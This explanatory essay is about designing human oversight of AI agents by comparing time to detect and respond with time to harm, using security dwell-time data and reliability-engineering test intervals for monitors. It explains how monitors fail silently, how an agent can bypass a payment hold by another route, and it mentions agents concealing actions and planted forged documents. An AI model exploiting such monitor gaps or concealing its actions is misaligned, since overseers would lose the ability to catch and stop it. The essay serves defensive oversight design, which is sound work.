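# Time to Detect versus Time to Harm: Choosing How to Oversee an AI Agent

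## Oversight regimes and the two times to compare

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages, changing database records and paying bills. They make mistakes, so whoever sets an agent to work has to decide how closely people should watch it. A person can follow every step, approve certain steps before they happen, check the results the next morning, or do none of these. One way to choose is to compare how long a mistake takes to do irreversible damage with how long people take to notice and stop it. If the damage happens sooner, checking comes too late for this run, though it may still help with the next.

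### Agents and chatbots

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in who takes the last step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own process and its own use of tools. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs something from a person. In Anthropic's example, its model Claude reads photos of receipts from a business trip, extracts each amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. A chatbot could turn the same photos into a table, but the employee would have to type the figures into the system and might well spot a wrong one while doing so.

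A journalist asked Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the purchase among 695 incidents drawn from two public repositories. A chatbot would have answered with a list of shops, and a bad entry would have done no harm until somebody acted on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says reliability matters more for agents partly because their failures can do harm directly, with no opportunity for a person to step in.

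Still, oversight regimes differ by degree. Wang and colleagues look at how much a system completes between points of human involvement, and they stress that the deployer sets that interval. The same model on the same task can fail differently under different settings, so the deployer still has to choose how to oversee it, even when the model improves.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

Under *live supervision*, a person or program monitors the agent while it works and can stop it. An *approval gate* holds an action until a person or program approves it. *After-the-fact review* means checking outputs, logs or results after the actions have taken effect. An agent runs *unattended* when it has no live supervision, even if someone reviews its work afterwards.

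Most real oversight regimes are mixtures. Anthropic lets users set a permission for each kind of action (always allow, needs approval, block), so Claude can read a calendar freely but has to ask before sending an invitation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, describes another common mixture, the escalation trigger. The agent runs alone until a particular risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, then stops and waits for a person.

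The most careful published account of the timing is Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which begins by distinguishing a gate from a switch. A gate stops the process until a human approves it, while a switch lets the process run by default and allows the human to interrupt it. Baum and Laux think the human's role differs in kind between the two, although an older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the human has a limited time to veto", as if the second were only slightly more automatic. For example, if an agent works at night while the person in charge is asleep, a gate leaves the action undone, but a veto window lets it go ahead.

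They then sort the switch-like arrangements by timing:

- *Synchronous* oversight is monitoring in real time, with the power to intervene at once. This is live supervision.
- *Asynchronous* oversight is periodic review, such as reading daily logs or running a weekly audit. This is after-the-fact review.
- *Anticipatory* oversight means setting limits and authorisations before the system runs, and revising them in the light of how it behaved.

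Anticipatory oversight needs its own name because people can sometimes influence a system only before it acts. A car's emergency brake, for example, acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, the limits someone set in advance are the only human influence on an unattended agent while it runs. Data & Society (2026) drew nearly the same distinctions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calling the three kinds real-time monitoring, post-hoc auditing and steering.

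Baum and Laux would not count a gate as oversight just because a person has to click "approve", since that person may click without judging anything. Other writers use "oversight" more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints alongside monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. The broader usage is more convenient for comparing delays.

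Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous if the human can intervene before the output takes effect, however long the review takes. If a company releases decisions only after a batch review, they call this "synchronous with latency". Asynchronous review comes after the decision, so on their account it can only shape later ones. That is right about the decision, but their scheme needs an addition because the damage may not have happened yet. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes catch after the payment but still in time to reverse it. To prevent lasting harm, oversight must catch the problem while it can still be reversed, and that window can stay open long after the action took effect.

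### One mistake on a timeline

If an agent writes a wrong value into a record, the first sign of the error appears some time later, perhaps as an odd line in a log or a complaint from a customer. Later still, a person or a monitoring program recognises that sign as evidence of an error. Somebody then has to halt the agent, cut off its access and restore what it changed. The first damage that nobody can fully undo may happen before or after any of these events.

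Three intervals on this line are enough to work with.

- **Time to harm (H)** runs from the mistake to the first damage that nobody can fully undo.
- **Time to detect (D)** runs from the mistake to the moment someone or something recognises it as a mistake.
- **Response time (R)** runs from that recognition to the moment when someone has stopped the mistake and contained its effects.

Oversight prevents lasting harm only if

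$$D + R < H.$$

Car makers already follow a rule of this form. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. Security engineers have a similar formula for break-ins. For AI, Manheim and Homewood identify the relevant factors but do not combine them into a formula. They hold that live oversight depends on how fast the system and the harm move relative to human attention and reaction time, while later review depends on delay and on whether anyone can still reverse the action.

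D starts when the agent makes the mistake, not when the first sign of it appears. Having someone watch shortens the time between the first sign and recognition, but not the time before any sign appears. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching an AI model change code in a complex system in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the people developing the system often don't understand what a change will do. D may still be a week even if a supervisor watches the screen throughout. If nobody ever recognises the mistake, D has no end and exceeds H, however large H is.

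R is a separate term because people tend to assume it is zero. Wang and colleagues describe an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent start mass-deleting the messages in her Gmail inbox. She saw the problem while it was happening, so D was short. But the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Her intervention presumably saved the rest of the inbox. The inequality concerns only the *first* lasting damage, so even when it fails, a late stop can still limit the total.

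The same collection includes incidents in which each of the other terms was the problem. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with inverted logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. D was far too long in this case, because nothing in the publishing process caught the flaw before more than 170 applications shipped with it. In another case, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, so H was close to zero. Wang and colleagues coded 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 54 of them the agent was working with high autonomy. These counts include only incidents that reached the public record, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

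An approval gate lengthens H, the other side of the inequality, for as long as an action waits, because the action can do no damage until it is approved. This works only if the agent stops before acting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action. If an approver allows a mistaken action, the time to harm starts running again, and everyone now believes that somebody has checked the action.

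### A night of invoices

At a hypothetical company, an agent reconciles supplier invoices overnight. From 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., it matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, posts the matches to the ledger, and pays whatever is due. Nobody watches it work, but an accountant comes in at 8:30 a.m. and reviews the log.

At 23:10 on Monday, the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order because the supplier has two open orders for nearly the same sum. This charges the cost to the wrong department. The accountant spots the error at 9:00 on Tuesday and reverses the entry by 9:10, so D is 9 hours 50 minutes and R is 10 minutes. The wrong entry would have done no lasting harm until Friday at 17:00, when the company sends its monthly accounts to its lender, so H is just under 90 hours. D and R add up to 10 hours, so the accountant could have checked the entry a day later and still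 corrected it in time.

At 1:30 the same night, the agent reads a forged invoice that gives new bank details for a familiar supplier. It updates the supplier's record and sends £18,400 by instant transfer at 2:00. By 2:40 the thief has moved the money out of reach, so H is 70 minutes. The accountant reaches that line of the log at 9:20 and needs another 25 minutes to get the bank to act, so D + R is 8 hours 15 minutes. Morning review is about seven hours too late, and it would still have been too late if the accountant had started work at seven.

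The agent, the accountant and the log were the same in both cases. Only H was very different, and it depends on the kind of mistake more than on its size: had the agent paid an honest supplier £18,400 twice, a refund would probably have put things right weeks later. So it makes little sense to pronounce one verdict on "the invoice agent". Morning review is good enough for mismatched orders and useless for forged bank details. A supervisor awake at 1:30 might have caught the forgery before the transfer went out. A gate on changes to bank details would have held the payment until morning, at a cost of perhaps five minutes of the accountant's day, and left the rest of the night's work unattended. (All of these times are known exactly only because they are made up; real values of H and D are uncertain, which complicates the choice a good deal.)

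### What watching costs

Live supervision might have saved the £18,400, but someone would have to watch the whole eight-hour run every night, and a clerk could perhaps reconcile the invoices by hand in not much more time. Watching uses up the human time that delegation was meant to save. Approving every action has the same problem, and the *Singapore Consensus* calls it impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. Yet Wang and colleagues observe that practitioners often end up choosing between the extremes of an agent that reports only when the whole task is done and a person who reviews and approves every step.

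Reviewing an agent's work takes hours and also wears out the reviewer's attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too much oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating, and can also make reviews worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. To address this, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan before the agent acts and can still interrupt later. This mode requires far fewer approvals, but it protects only against mistakes that are visible in the plan. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and list this among the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

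Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless want people to judge an agent's operations in real time, because reviewing outputs alone misses errors. They want developers to redesign the tools so that overseers can keep up. Real-time oversight seems right for mistakes with a short H, since later checks can't help unless a gate holds the action back. The case for it is much weaker when H is several days. Their own evidence is that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, while an accountant who reads the log later can at least set the pace.

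Later review takes far less reviewer time per task. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their interventions mattered. By the time they read a conversation, the student already had the answer, so their feedback could only improve later answers. Faas and colleagues expect this kind of work to become more common anyway, because reviewers who don't have to be present while the system runs can cover much more of what it does.

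## What security learned by comparing protection time with detection time

The break-in formula that resembles D + R < H comes from Winn Schwartau, a security writer who introduced the idea in 1999 under the name *time-based security*. He objects to "fortress mentality", the habit of judging a network by how strong its walls are. Nobody knows how long a firewall will hold against an attack that nobody has seen yet. But a company can time its own alarms and its own staff, so Schwartau measures everything in time:

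$$P > D + R.$$

*Protection time* P is how long a barrier keeps an attacker out, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender takes to react. Banks choose vaults by protection time, measured as how long a torch of a given temperature needs to burn through the wall. A vault that resists for an hour is good enough if the guards reliably arrive within twenty minutes.

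P corresponds to an agent's H, except that P ends when the barrier fails, while H ends at the first lasting damage, which may come much later.

### Two minutes in a jewellery store

Schwartau's main example is a jewellery store with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow breaks the glass, so P = 0. The sensors pick up the crash within a second, so D = 1 second. The alarm then takes 20 seconds to dial the police. The police take 20 seconds to check the call and another 20 to send a car, which needs one to four minutes to arrive. With the shortest drive, R is 120 seconds and D + R is 121 seconds.

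The store fails the test, but the alarm is still worth having. When P = 0, Schwartau calls the sum the *exposure time*,

$$E = D + R,$$

and asks how much the thieves can carry off before it runs out. An insurer can put a price on two minutes of theft. He recommends assuming P = 0 for computer networks in general, since nobody has measured how strong their defences are, and then working to bring D and R down.

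The 121 seconds is based on the fastest police car, which is what robbers planning a getaway would assume. The owner should assume the slowest, and a four-minute drive makes the exposure 301 seconds. Anyone who oversees an agent is in the owner's position and should plan for the longest D + R they can expect.

If P is more than zero, damage can accumulate for a time equal to D + R − P. For the forged invoice, with H in place of P, that is about seven hours in which the agent could keep paying the same thief.

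Schwartau does the same calculation for a company network whose intrusion detector spots an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes 5, and fixing the problem takes 2. The exposure is therefore 9 minutes 10 seconds, and a faster detector could cut it by at most 10 seconds. He admits that the 5 minutes is optimistic, and he has seen notification alone take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

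Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, describe a hijacking in which the only problem was R. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome took over the plane and headed for Geneva. Detection took no effort, because he told ground control what he had done. But the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays, so the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without an escort.

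Schwartau thinks reaction is the most critical part of the formula and the one that companies overlook. He has watched firms come almost to a halt during an attack because nobody had decided who could do what. He recommends a written policy under which an administrator who sees condition A takes reaction B first and calls management afterwards. Likewise, if the person reading an AI agent's log at night has to wake a manager before suspending the agent, the reaction time R includes the time the manager takes to answer.

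### Delay counts only after detection

People who design buildings to resist intruders follow a related rule, set out in the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*. When a sensor goes off, a race begins between the intruder, who must get through the remaining barriers, and the guards, who must assess the alarm and travel to the scene. An undetected intruder can eventually get through any barrier, so barriers are there to add time after the alarm. The designer adds up the time needed to break through each barrier and move between them, counting from the first point of detection, so a fence the intruder crosses before that point adds nothing to the total.

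The rule follows from Schwartau's formula, provided that D starts when the attack starts. Suppose an intruder needs 4 minutes to cut a fence that has no sensor, then 3 minutes to break through a wall that has one, and the guards need 5 minutes to arrive. P is 7 minutes and R is 5. The alarm sounds only when the intruder reaches the wall, so D is 4 minutes, D + R is 9, and the guards are 2 minutes late. A fence that takes twice as long to cut raises P to 11 minutes and D + R to 13, so the guards are still 2 minutes late. Putting a sensor on the original fence cuts D to almost nothing, and the guards arrive with about 2 minutes to spare.

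This matters for agents because a waiting period, such as holding every payment to a new bank account for a few hours, is easy to add and would make many people feel safer. In the invoice example, a four-hour hold would release the forged payment at 6:00, and the money would be out of reach by 6:40. The accountant doesn't get the bank to act until 9:45, so the hold would only delay the theft. An eight-hour hold would release the payment at 10:00, and the accountant would stop it with 15 minutes to spare. On a Friday night, the same hold would end on Saturday morning, with nobody in the office.

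A waiting period helps only if someone or something checks the action during it, and if it lasts long enough for both the check and the response. A person who never looks at pending payments gains nothing from a hold, however long it is. An approval gate avoids this problem because it has no timer.

The handbook also warns that the walls, roof, floor and doors around an asset must all offer the same delay, since intruders can choose the weakest. Agents can also bypass a delay, even without meaning any harm. If payments through the accounting system wait for eight hours but the agent can also email instructions to the bank, the hold covers only one of the two routes.

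Even with every route covered, the designer has to decide what counts as a loss, because that determines how quickly guards must respond. In the handbook's example of a factory with an alarmed fence, guards have about 2 minutes to stop an intruder from entering the building, but about 6 minutes to stop the same intruder from touching the sensitive material.

### Dwell time

Security firms measure detection time as *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is in a system before someone detects the intrusion. Dwell time corresponds to D and leaves out R. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 2011 the median was 416 days.

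Dwell times varied widely around the median. Victims discovered 41.5% of the intrusions within a week, but 6% lasted more than a year. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities and send their pay to the regime. For ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt a victim's files and demand money to release them, the median was 9 days.

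A short dwell time can mean that the defence failed. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom demand. These intrusions were detected quickly because the attackers revealed them after doing the damage. SecurityWeek's *The Battle Continues* (2024) says that successful ransomware attacks were lowering the median dwell time in 2023, when it fell from 16 days to 10. Mandiant's testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, typically reached their goals in five to seven days, so detection after 10 days would still have come too late.

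The median therefore mixes two different problems. With ransomware, H is short, and a company needs faster detection, faster response or better barriers. With espionage, the intruder may stay for months, gradually taking more information, and the main difficulty is detecting the intrusion at all. A company that cut its detection time from 14 days to 7 would still be too late to stop a ransomware group that finishes in 3, but it would give a spy a week less to work.

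The recent rise is similarly ambiguous. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says the likely cause is that intruders have become better at evading defences. But the mix of cases also changed, with espionage groups rising from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered. The median for intrusions that companies found themselves stayed at about 9 days. Most companies may therefore have become no slower at detecting the same kind of attack.

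Intruders can also stay hidden for longer than companies keep the evidence. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time of 393 days for intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they can't tell how the intruder got in. Reviewing an agent's actions after the fact likewise requires logs that last longer than D.

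### Twenty-two seconds

Many criminal groups specialise. One group gets into a network, perhaps through a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another that steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off was more than 8 hours in 2022. Mandiant found that it was 22 seconds in 2025. Schwartau's 9 minutes 10 seconds is 25 times as long.

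The 22 seconds measures the time to the hand-off, not the time to harm. Mandiant dates the hand-off from the earliest activity it can attribute to the second group, and often that activity is just the first group's software automatically installing the second group's. The second group may not start working in the network until later. In one ransomware case, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the first infection, and the second group began exploring by hand about 45 minutes later. A defender who took the first alert seriously would have had nearly two hours to respond before that exploration began.

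The first alert usually looks trivial, and overloaded security teams leave such alerts for later. Mandiant describes a company that suffered two such intrusions in succession, both starting when someone downloaded a fake version of legitimate software. The first ended with stolen customer data and ransomware across the network. The staff were already wary during the second, and they removed the intruders within two hours. Even then, they missed the download that let the second group in and reacted to its later activity.

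### The intrusions that nobody found

Dwell-time figures cover only intrusions that someone has found. If an intruder broke in three years ago and is still undetected, the case is missing from the data. It will enter the data in the year someone discovers it and raise that year's median, even though the discovery improves the victim's security.

Intrusions that are never found can make the true median much longer than the published one. Nobody knows what proportion stay hidden, but suppose companies find 60 of every 100 intrusions and never find the other 40. The median over all 100 is then roughly the fiftieth-fastest detection, five-sixths of the way through the 60 that companies found. In Mandiant's distribution, a case at that point took between one and six months to find, compared with 14 days for the published median. If more than half of all intrusions stay hidden, the true median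 has no upper limit. Mandiant's sample also covers only its own investigations, so it isn't representative of companies in general.

Farhang and Grossklags examined a database of 5,856 publicly disclosed breaches, of which 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software. Only 150 of those entries gave an exact discovery time. These 150 breaches took an average of 198 days to discover, but a few cases that lasted years raised the average, and 72% were discovered sooner.

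The database had little data on protection time. Only 5 entries gave an exact time for the theft of data, and in all 4 of those that also gave an exact discovery time, the thieves had taken the data before anyone noticed. Farhang and Grossklags treat this as only a preliminary sign that protection time is shorter than detection time. They also found that many contributors had recorded a containment time shorter than the discovery time, which is impossible if both are measured from the break-in, as the database's rules require. These contributors had probably measured containment time from discovery, which gives something closer to R.

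### A game of checking and attacking

Farhang and Grossklags also built a mathematical model of time-based security, in which an attacker and a defender compete to control one resource, such as a server. The attacker launches an attack every $t_A$ days, and each attack needs $p$ days to succeed. The defender checks the server every $t_D$ days. If an attack has already succeeded, the check takes $d$ days to reveal it, and the defender needs another $r$ days to restore the server. Attacks, checks and repairs all have a cost, and each player tries to maximize its time in control of the server minus its own costs.

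Here $d$ is narrower than D because it leaves out the wait for the next check. That wait can be most of D. The accountant found the mismatched order after 9 hours 50 minutes, and all but the last half hour of that time passed before the working day began.

The results depend on how often the defender checks. If there is always time for a check and a full repair between one attack and the next, the defender controls the server for this share of the time:

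$$1 - \frac{t_D/2 + d + r}{t_A}.$$

After a successful attack, the attacker keeps control for half a checking interval on average, plus the time for detection and repair. With attacks every 60 days, checks every 10, and one day each for detection and repair, the attacker is in control for 7 days out of 60, or 12% of the time. Checking every 5 days would cut this to 7.5%. Increasing the protection time $p$, so that each attack takes longer, would not change it.

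If checks are so rare that at least one attack always succeeds between them, the share becomes

$$\frac{t_A/2 + p}{t_D}.$$

Now $d$ and $r$ have dropped out. With faster repair, the defender regains the server sooner, but the next successful attack also comes sooner. With attacks every 60 days, a protection time of 2 days and checks every 90 days, the defender is in control only 36% of the time, however fast the repairs. The main lesson from the model is that a defender who checks often should work on detection and reaction, while one who checks rarely can gain only from stronger protection or more frequent checks.

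Checking more often isn't always worth the cost. When attacks are infrequent, the best interval between checks in the model is $\sqrt{2 t_A c_k}$, where $c_k$ is the cost of a check, so attacks that come four times as often call for checks only twice as often. Reliability engineers face a similar trade-off in periodic testing. In one numerical example, where a check costs ten times as much as an attack, neither player can do better by changing only its own rate when the attacker moves every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9. By the formula for rare checks, the defender then controls the server about 36% of the time.

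Some of this comes from the way Farhang and Grossklags set up the game. Their defender can never detect an attack in progress, so a slow attack is no easier to stop than a fast one. The game therefore cannot address whether the police can reach the jewellery store before the thieves leave. They also leave out attacks that a check fails to reveal, and they measure loss by how long the attacker is in control, as if each day did equal damage. That measure suits an agent that keeps posting costs to the wrong department until somebody notices, but it poorly describes a single transfer to a thief, where the loss is complete within the hour.

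### Intruders and honest mistakes

Intruders try to evade detection, but an agent that misreads an invoice does not. Intruders choose how fast to work and how well to hide. Ransomware groups hurry, spies move slowly, and Mandiant has seen skilled intruders clear the system logs that would show what they did. An agent making an honest mistake doesn't rush to finish before the accountant arrives at 8:30, and it has no reason to wipe the log. Its past mistakes are therefore a fair guide to how long the next ones will take to cause damage and to be detected, at least until someone changes the model, the tools or the task. Past break-ins are a much worse guide to future ones, because criminals can reorganise and cut a delay from hours to seconds within three years.

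Schwartau's advice to assume P = 0 is also too pessimistic for most of what an agent does. He gives it because nobody can measure how long a network will resist an unknown attacker. But the company in the invoice example knows when its accounts go to the lender, and a wrong entry doesn't change that date. If the company assumed H = 0 for every entry, it would have to supervise or approve all of them.

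In other respects agents are harder to guard against. An agent already has a password and permission to act, so barriers that slow down an outsider don't slow it. Schwartau excludes insiders from his calculation of 9 minutes 10 seconds. Honest mistakes are also harder to notice than ransomware, because no ransom note reveals them. A wrong figure in a ledger looks much like a right one, just as the North Korean IT workers' activity looked like that of ordinary employees for a median of four months. Even so, neither 14 days nor 122 days is a usable estimate of D for an agent, and the evidence on how quickly reviewers find AI mistakes has to come from AI systems.

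The forged invoice falls between the two. The agent was honest, but a thief chose what it would read and moved the money out of reach within 40 minutes of the transfer. Where outsiders can plant instructions or false documents in what an agent reads, the company should assume the shortest H that a prepared thief could manage, even if its records of honest errors suggest a longer one. The same caution applies to an agent that conceals its actions, because D then depends on how well it hides them.

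## Hidden failures and test intervals in reliability engineering

Maintenance engineers also have to find unnoticed failures, though usually nobody is hiding them. A hospital's standby generator can have a flat starter battery for months while everything else in the building works as usual. Unless someone tries to start the generator in the meantime, the staff discover the problem during a power cut. Engineers have a formula for how often to test such equipment, and it applies fairly well to the monitors that watch an AI agent.

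### Failures that give no sign

The formula belongs to reliability-centred maintenance, a method developed in the airline industry for deciding which parts to inspect or replace, and when. Nowlan and Heap (1978), two United Airlines engineers, described it in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a report for the US Department of Defense. They reduced scheduled maintenance to four tasks. Mechanics can look for signs that an item is about to fail, rework it before a certain age, discard it before a certain age, or look for a failure that has already happened without the crew noticing. Engineers call the last task *failure-finding*.

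An *evident failure* is one that the people running the equipment notice during their normal work. If a hospital's mains supply fails, the lights go out. A *hidden failure* gives no sign until someone runs a test or needs the failed function. A relief valve that has stuck shut can go unnoticed until the pressure rises. Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, in *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, give the example of a standby radio, whose failure nobody notices while the main radio works. They cite an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden.

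Whether a failure is hidden depends on the instruments as well as the part. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003) describes components running in parallel when one would be enough. If two pumps share a job and neither has its own indicator, one can stop unnoticed. Everyone still believes the plant has a spare, but one more failure would leave it with no working pump. An indicator on each pump would make the first failure evident. In power grids, the relays that should isolate a fault can also fail silently. *Maintenance scheduling for multi-component systems with hidden failures* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2017) cites research that attributes most cascading blackouts to such failures.

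Both an agent's work and its oversight can have hidden failures. A wrong entry can sit unnoticed in a ledger, and the monitor that should have flagged it can stop working. Monitors are silent when they have nothing to report, so a failed monitor looks the same as a working one that has found no problems. Reviewing the agent's work finds the wrong entry, but finding the failed monitor requires testing the monitor itself.

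### How often to test

Suppose a device fails silently once every $M$ days on average, and its chance of failing is the same every day. Someone tests it every $T$ days, never overlooks a failure, and repairs it at once. If $T$ is much shorter than $M$, the chance of a failure between two tests is about $T/M$. The failure is equally likely to come at any point between them, so on average the device stays dead for half the interval, or $T/2$ days. The expected dead time per interval is therefore $T^2/(2M)$. Dividing by $T$ gives the share of time for which the device is out of action, its *unavailability* $U$:

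$$U \approx \frac{T}{2M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = 2MU.$$

This $T$ is the *failure-finding interval*. If a generator fails silently once in 2,000 days and the hospital will tolerate it being unavailable 1% of the time, the hospital should test it every 40 days.

The exact expression, under the same assumptions, is

$$U = 1 - \frac{M}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/M}\right).$$

The approximation is about 3% too high when $T$ is a tenth of $M$, and it gives 50% instead of 37% when $T$ equals $M$. It always overestimates, which is the safe direction, and the error hardly matters if the device is tested many times in its expected life.

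If nobody ever tests the device, $T$ is its whole working life, which is often 20 years for industrial safety systems, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*.

### When a mistake meets a dead monitor

A stuck relief valve causes an accident only if the pressure also rises. Engineers call this combination a *multiple failure*. If the two events are independent, the frequency of the multiple failure is the unavailability of the protective device times the frequency of the event it protects against.

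Suppose the monitor watching an agent fails silently about once in 1,000 days, perhaps because a password expires and it can no longer read the log. Someone tests it every 30 days, so it is down 30/2,000 = 1.5% of the time. If the agent makes four serious mistakes a year, about 0.06 of them a year meet a dead monitor, or one in roughly 17 years. (A working monitor also misses some mistakes, and those come on top.)

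A company that wants at most one such event in 50 years needs an unavailability of 0.5%, so it should test every 10 days. More generally, if the agent makes a serious mistake every $M_E$ days and the company will tolerate a multiple failure every $M_F$ days,

$$T = \frac{2 M M_E}{M_F}.$$

Maintenance software takes the same three inputs, as Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis* shows.

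The 2016 maintenance manual of NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, uses a more cautious calculation, which multiplies the chance that the device fails during the interval by the chance that the dangerous event occurs in the same interval. For the agent's monitor, that gives about 0.10 multiple failures a year instead of 0.06. The higher figure includes months when the mistake came before the monitor failed.

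A company might instead look for the cheapest interval. If a test costs $c_T$ and a mistake that slips past a dead monitor costs $c_F$, the average cost per day is $c_T/T + c_F T/(2 M M_E)$, which is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 M M_E\, c_T}{c_F}}.$$

If a test costs £50 and a missed mistake costs £20,000, the best interval between tests is about 21 days. The company then spends about £850 a year on tests and expects to lose about the same amount to missed mistakes. As in Farhang and Grossklags's game, the best testing rate grows only with the square root of the mistake rate.

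All of this applies to a device that spends most of its time on standby. IADC's *Maintenance Plan*, a glossary page from the drilling industry, calls the other kind a *continuous-mode* safety system, whose failure causes the hazardous event immediately. A spending cap is similar if the agent reaches it every night. The agent will overspend on the first night after the cap fails, so a monthly test is little use.

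### Testing a monitor

Lienhardt and colleagues describe testing a smoke detector by blowing smoke at it and checking that the alarm sounds. To test a switch that stops a machine when the oil pressure drops, someone lowers the pressure and checks whether the machine stops.

A company could test the invoice agent's monitor by planting a forged invoice from an invented supplier. It would then check that the monitor flags the invoice, that the alert reaches the right person's phone, and that this person can suspend the agent. Checking only that the monitoring program is running is much easier, but it would miss a failure such as the monitor reading an empty log.

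Even a small gap in the test can cause most of the monitor's downtime. Suppose the monthly test reveals 90% of the failures that occur, and nobody tests for the rest. Over three years, the failures that the test can find keep the monitor down about 1.35% of the time. The others keep it down about 5.3% of the time, because each one lasts for the rest of the three years.

Tests can also cause failures. NAVAIR warns that inspections which disturb a system may do this, and Bentley's calculator has an input for the chance that a test leaves the device inoperative. Suppose someone puts the monitor into test mode and, once in 200 tests, forgets to switch it back. Each lapse lasts until the next test, so these lapses add 0.5 percentage points to the unavailability however often the tests take place. Moving from monthly to weekly tests cuts the unavailability from other failures from 1.5% to 0.35%,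 but the total is still 0.85%.

Another approach makes the hidden failure evident. Analog Devices describes the *watchdog timer*, which puts a machine into a safe state unless it receives a reset signal on time. An agent could likewise pause whenever its monitor has not checked in for a minute. This deals with a monitor that has crashed, but not with one that still checks in but fails to detect problems.

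The alert that reports a dead monitor can fail too. MathPages' *Latencies and Periodic Repairs* analyses a vehicle with a protection feature that is tested automatically before every two-hour mission. Two lights warn the crew if the feature has failed, but the lights can fail without anyone knowing. Checking the feature directly every 150 hours gives an average probability, normalised per flight hour, of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ that the feature and both lights have all failed. Checking only the lights every 1,000 hours lowers this to about 1 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 40 times lower.

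The size of that gain depends on the failure rates in the example, but the reason for it applies generally. As long as a light works, the crew benefits from an automatic test before every mission. So if an agent's monitor already tests itself each night, the most useful manual check may be whether a message reporting the monitor's failure would reach anyone.

### Hazards that develop in seconds

Regular tests show that a protective device works, but it must also be fast enough. Process plants judge this by *process safety time*, which corresponds to H. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines this period as starting at a failure that could lead to a hazardous event. As Analog Devices quotes the definition, the period ends at "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent the event. Under IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, it ends at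 the hazardous event. The difference matters when a process keeps heating up after the valve has closed.

Automatic protection has to detect the fault and finish reacting within this time. In the worst case, a fault appears just after one self-check and waits for the next, so the requirement is

$$\text{test interval} + \text{reaction time} < \text{process safety time}.$$

The whole test interval counts here, not half of it, because the protection must always act in time, not just on average. If a controller checks itself every 200 milliseconds and takes 500 milliseconds to stop a motor, the process safety time must be longer than 700 milliseconds.

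The ISO 26262 rule for cars has the same form but uses different terms. The *fault-tolerant time interval* corresponds to process safety time. According to Analog Devices, the standard's *fault detection time interval* corresponds to the test interval, and its *fault handling time interval* corresponds to detection and reaction together.

Ed Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee and heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, says engineers have often misapplied process safety time. His example is a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing briefly, then the reactor warms up through its normal range, and the heat takes time to reach the sensor. The process safety time starts when the pump fails, but the safety system cannot act until the sensor reaches its trip point. If the vessel would burst after 8 minutes and the sensor trips after 6, the equipment has 2 minutes to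 act. In January 2025, Marszal said the committee planned to base the requirement on this shorter period, the *maximum equipment response time*.

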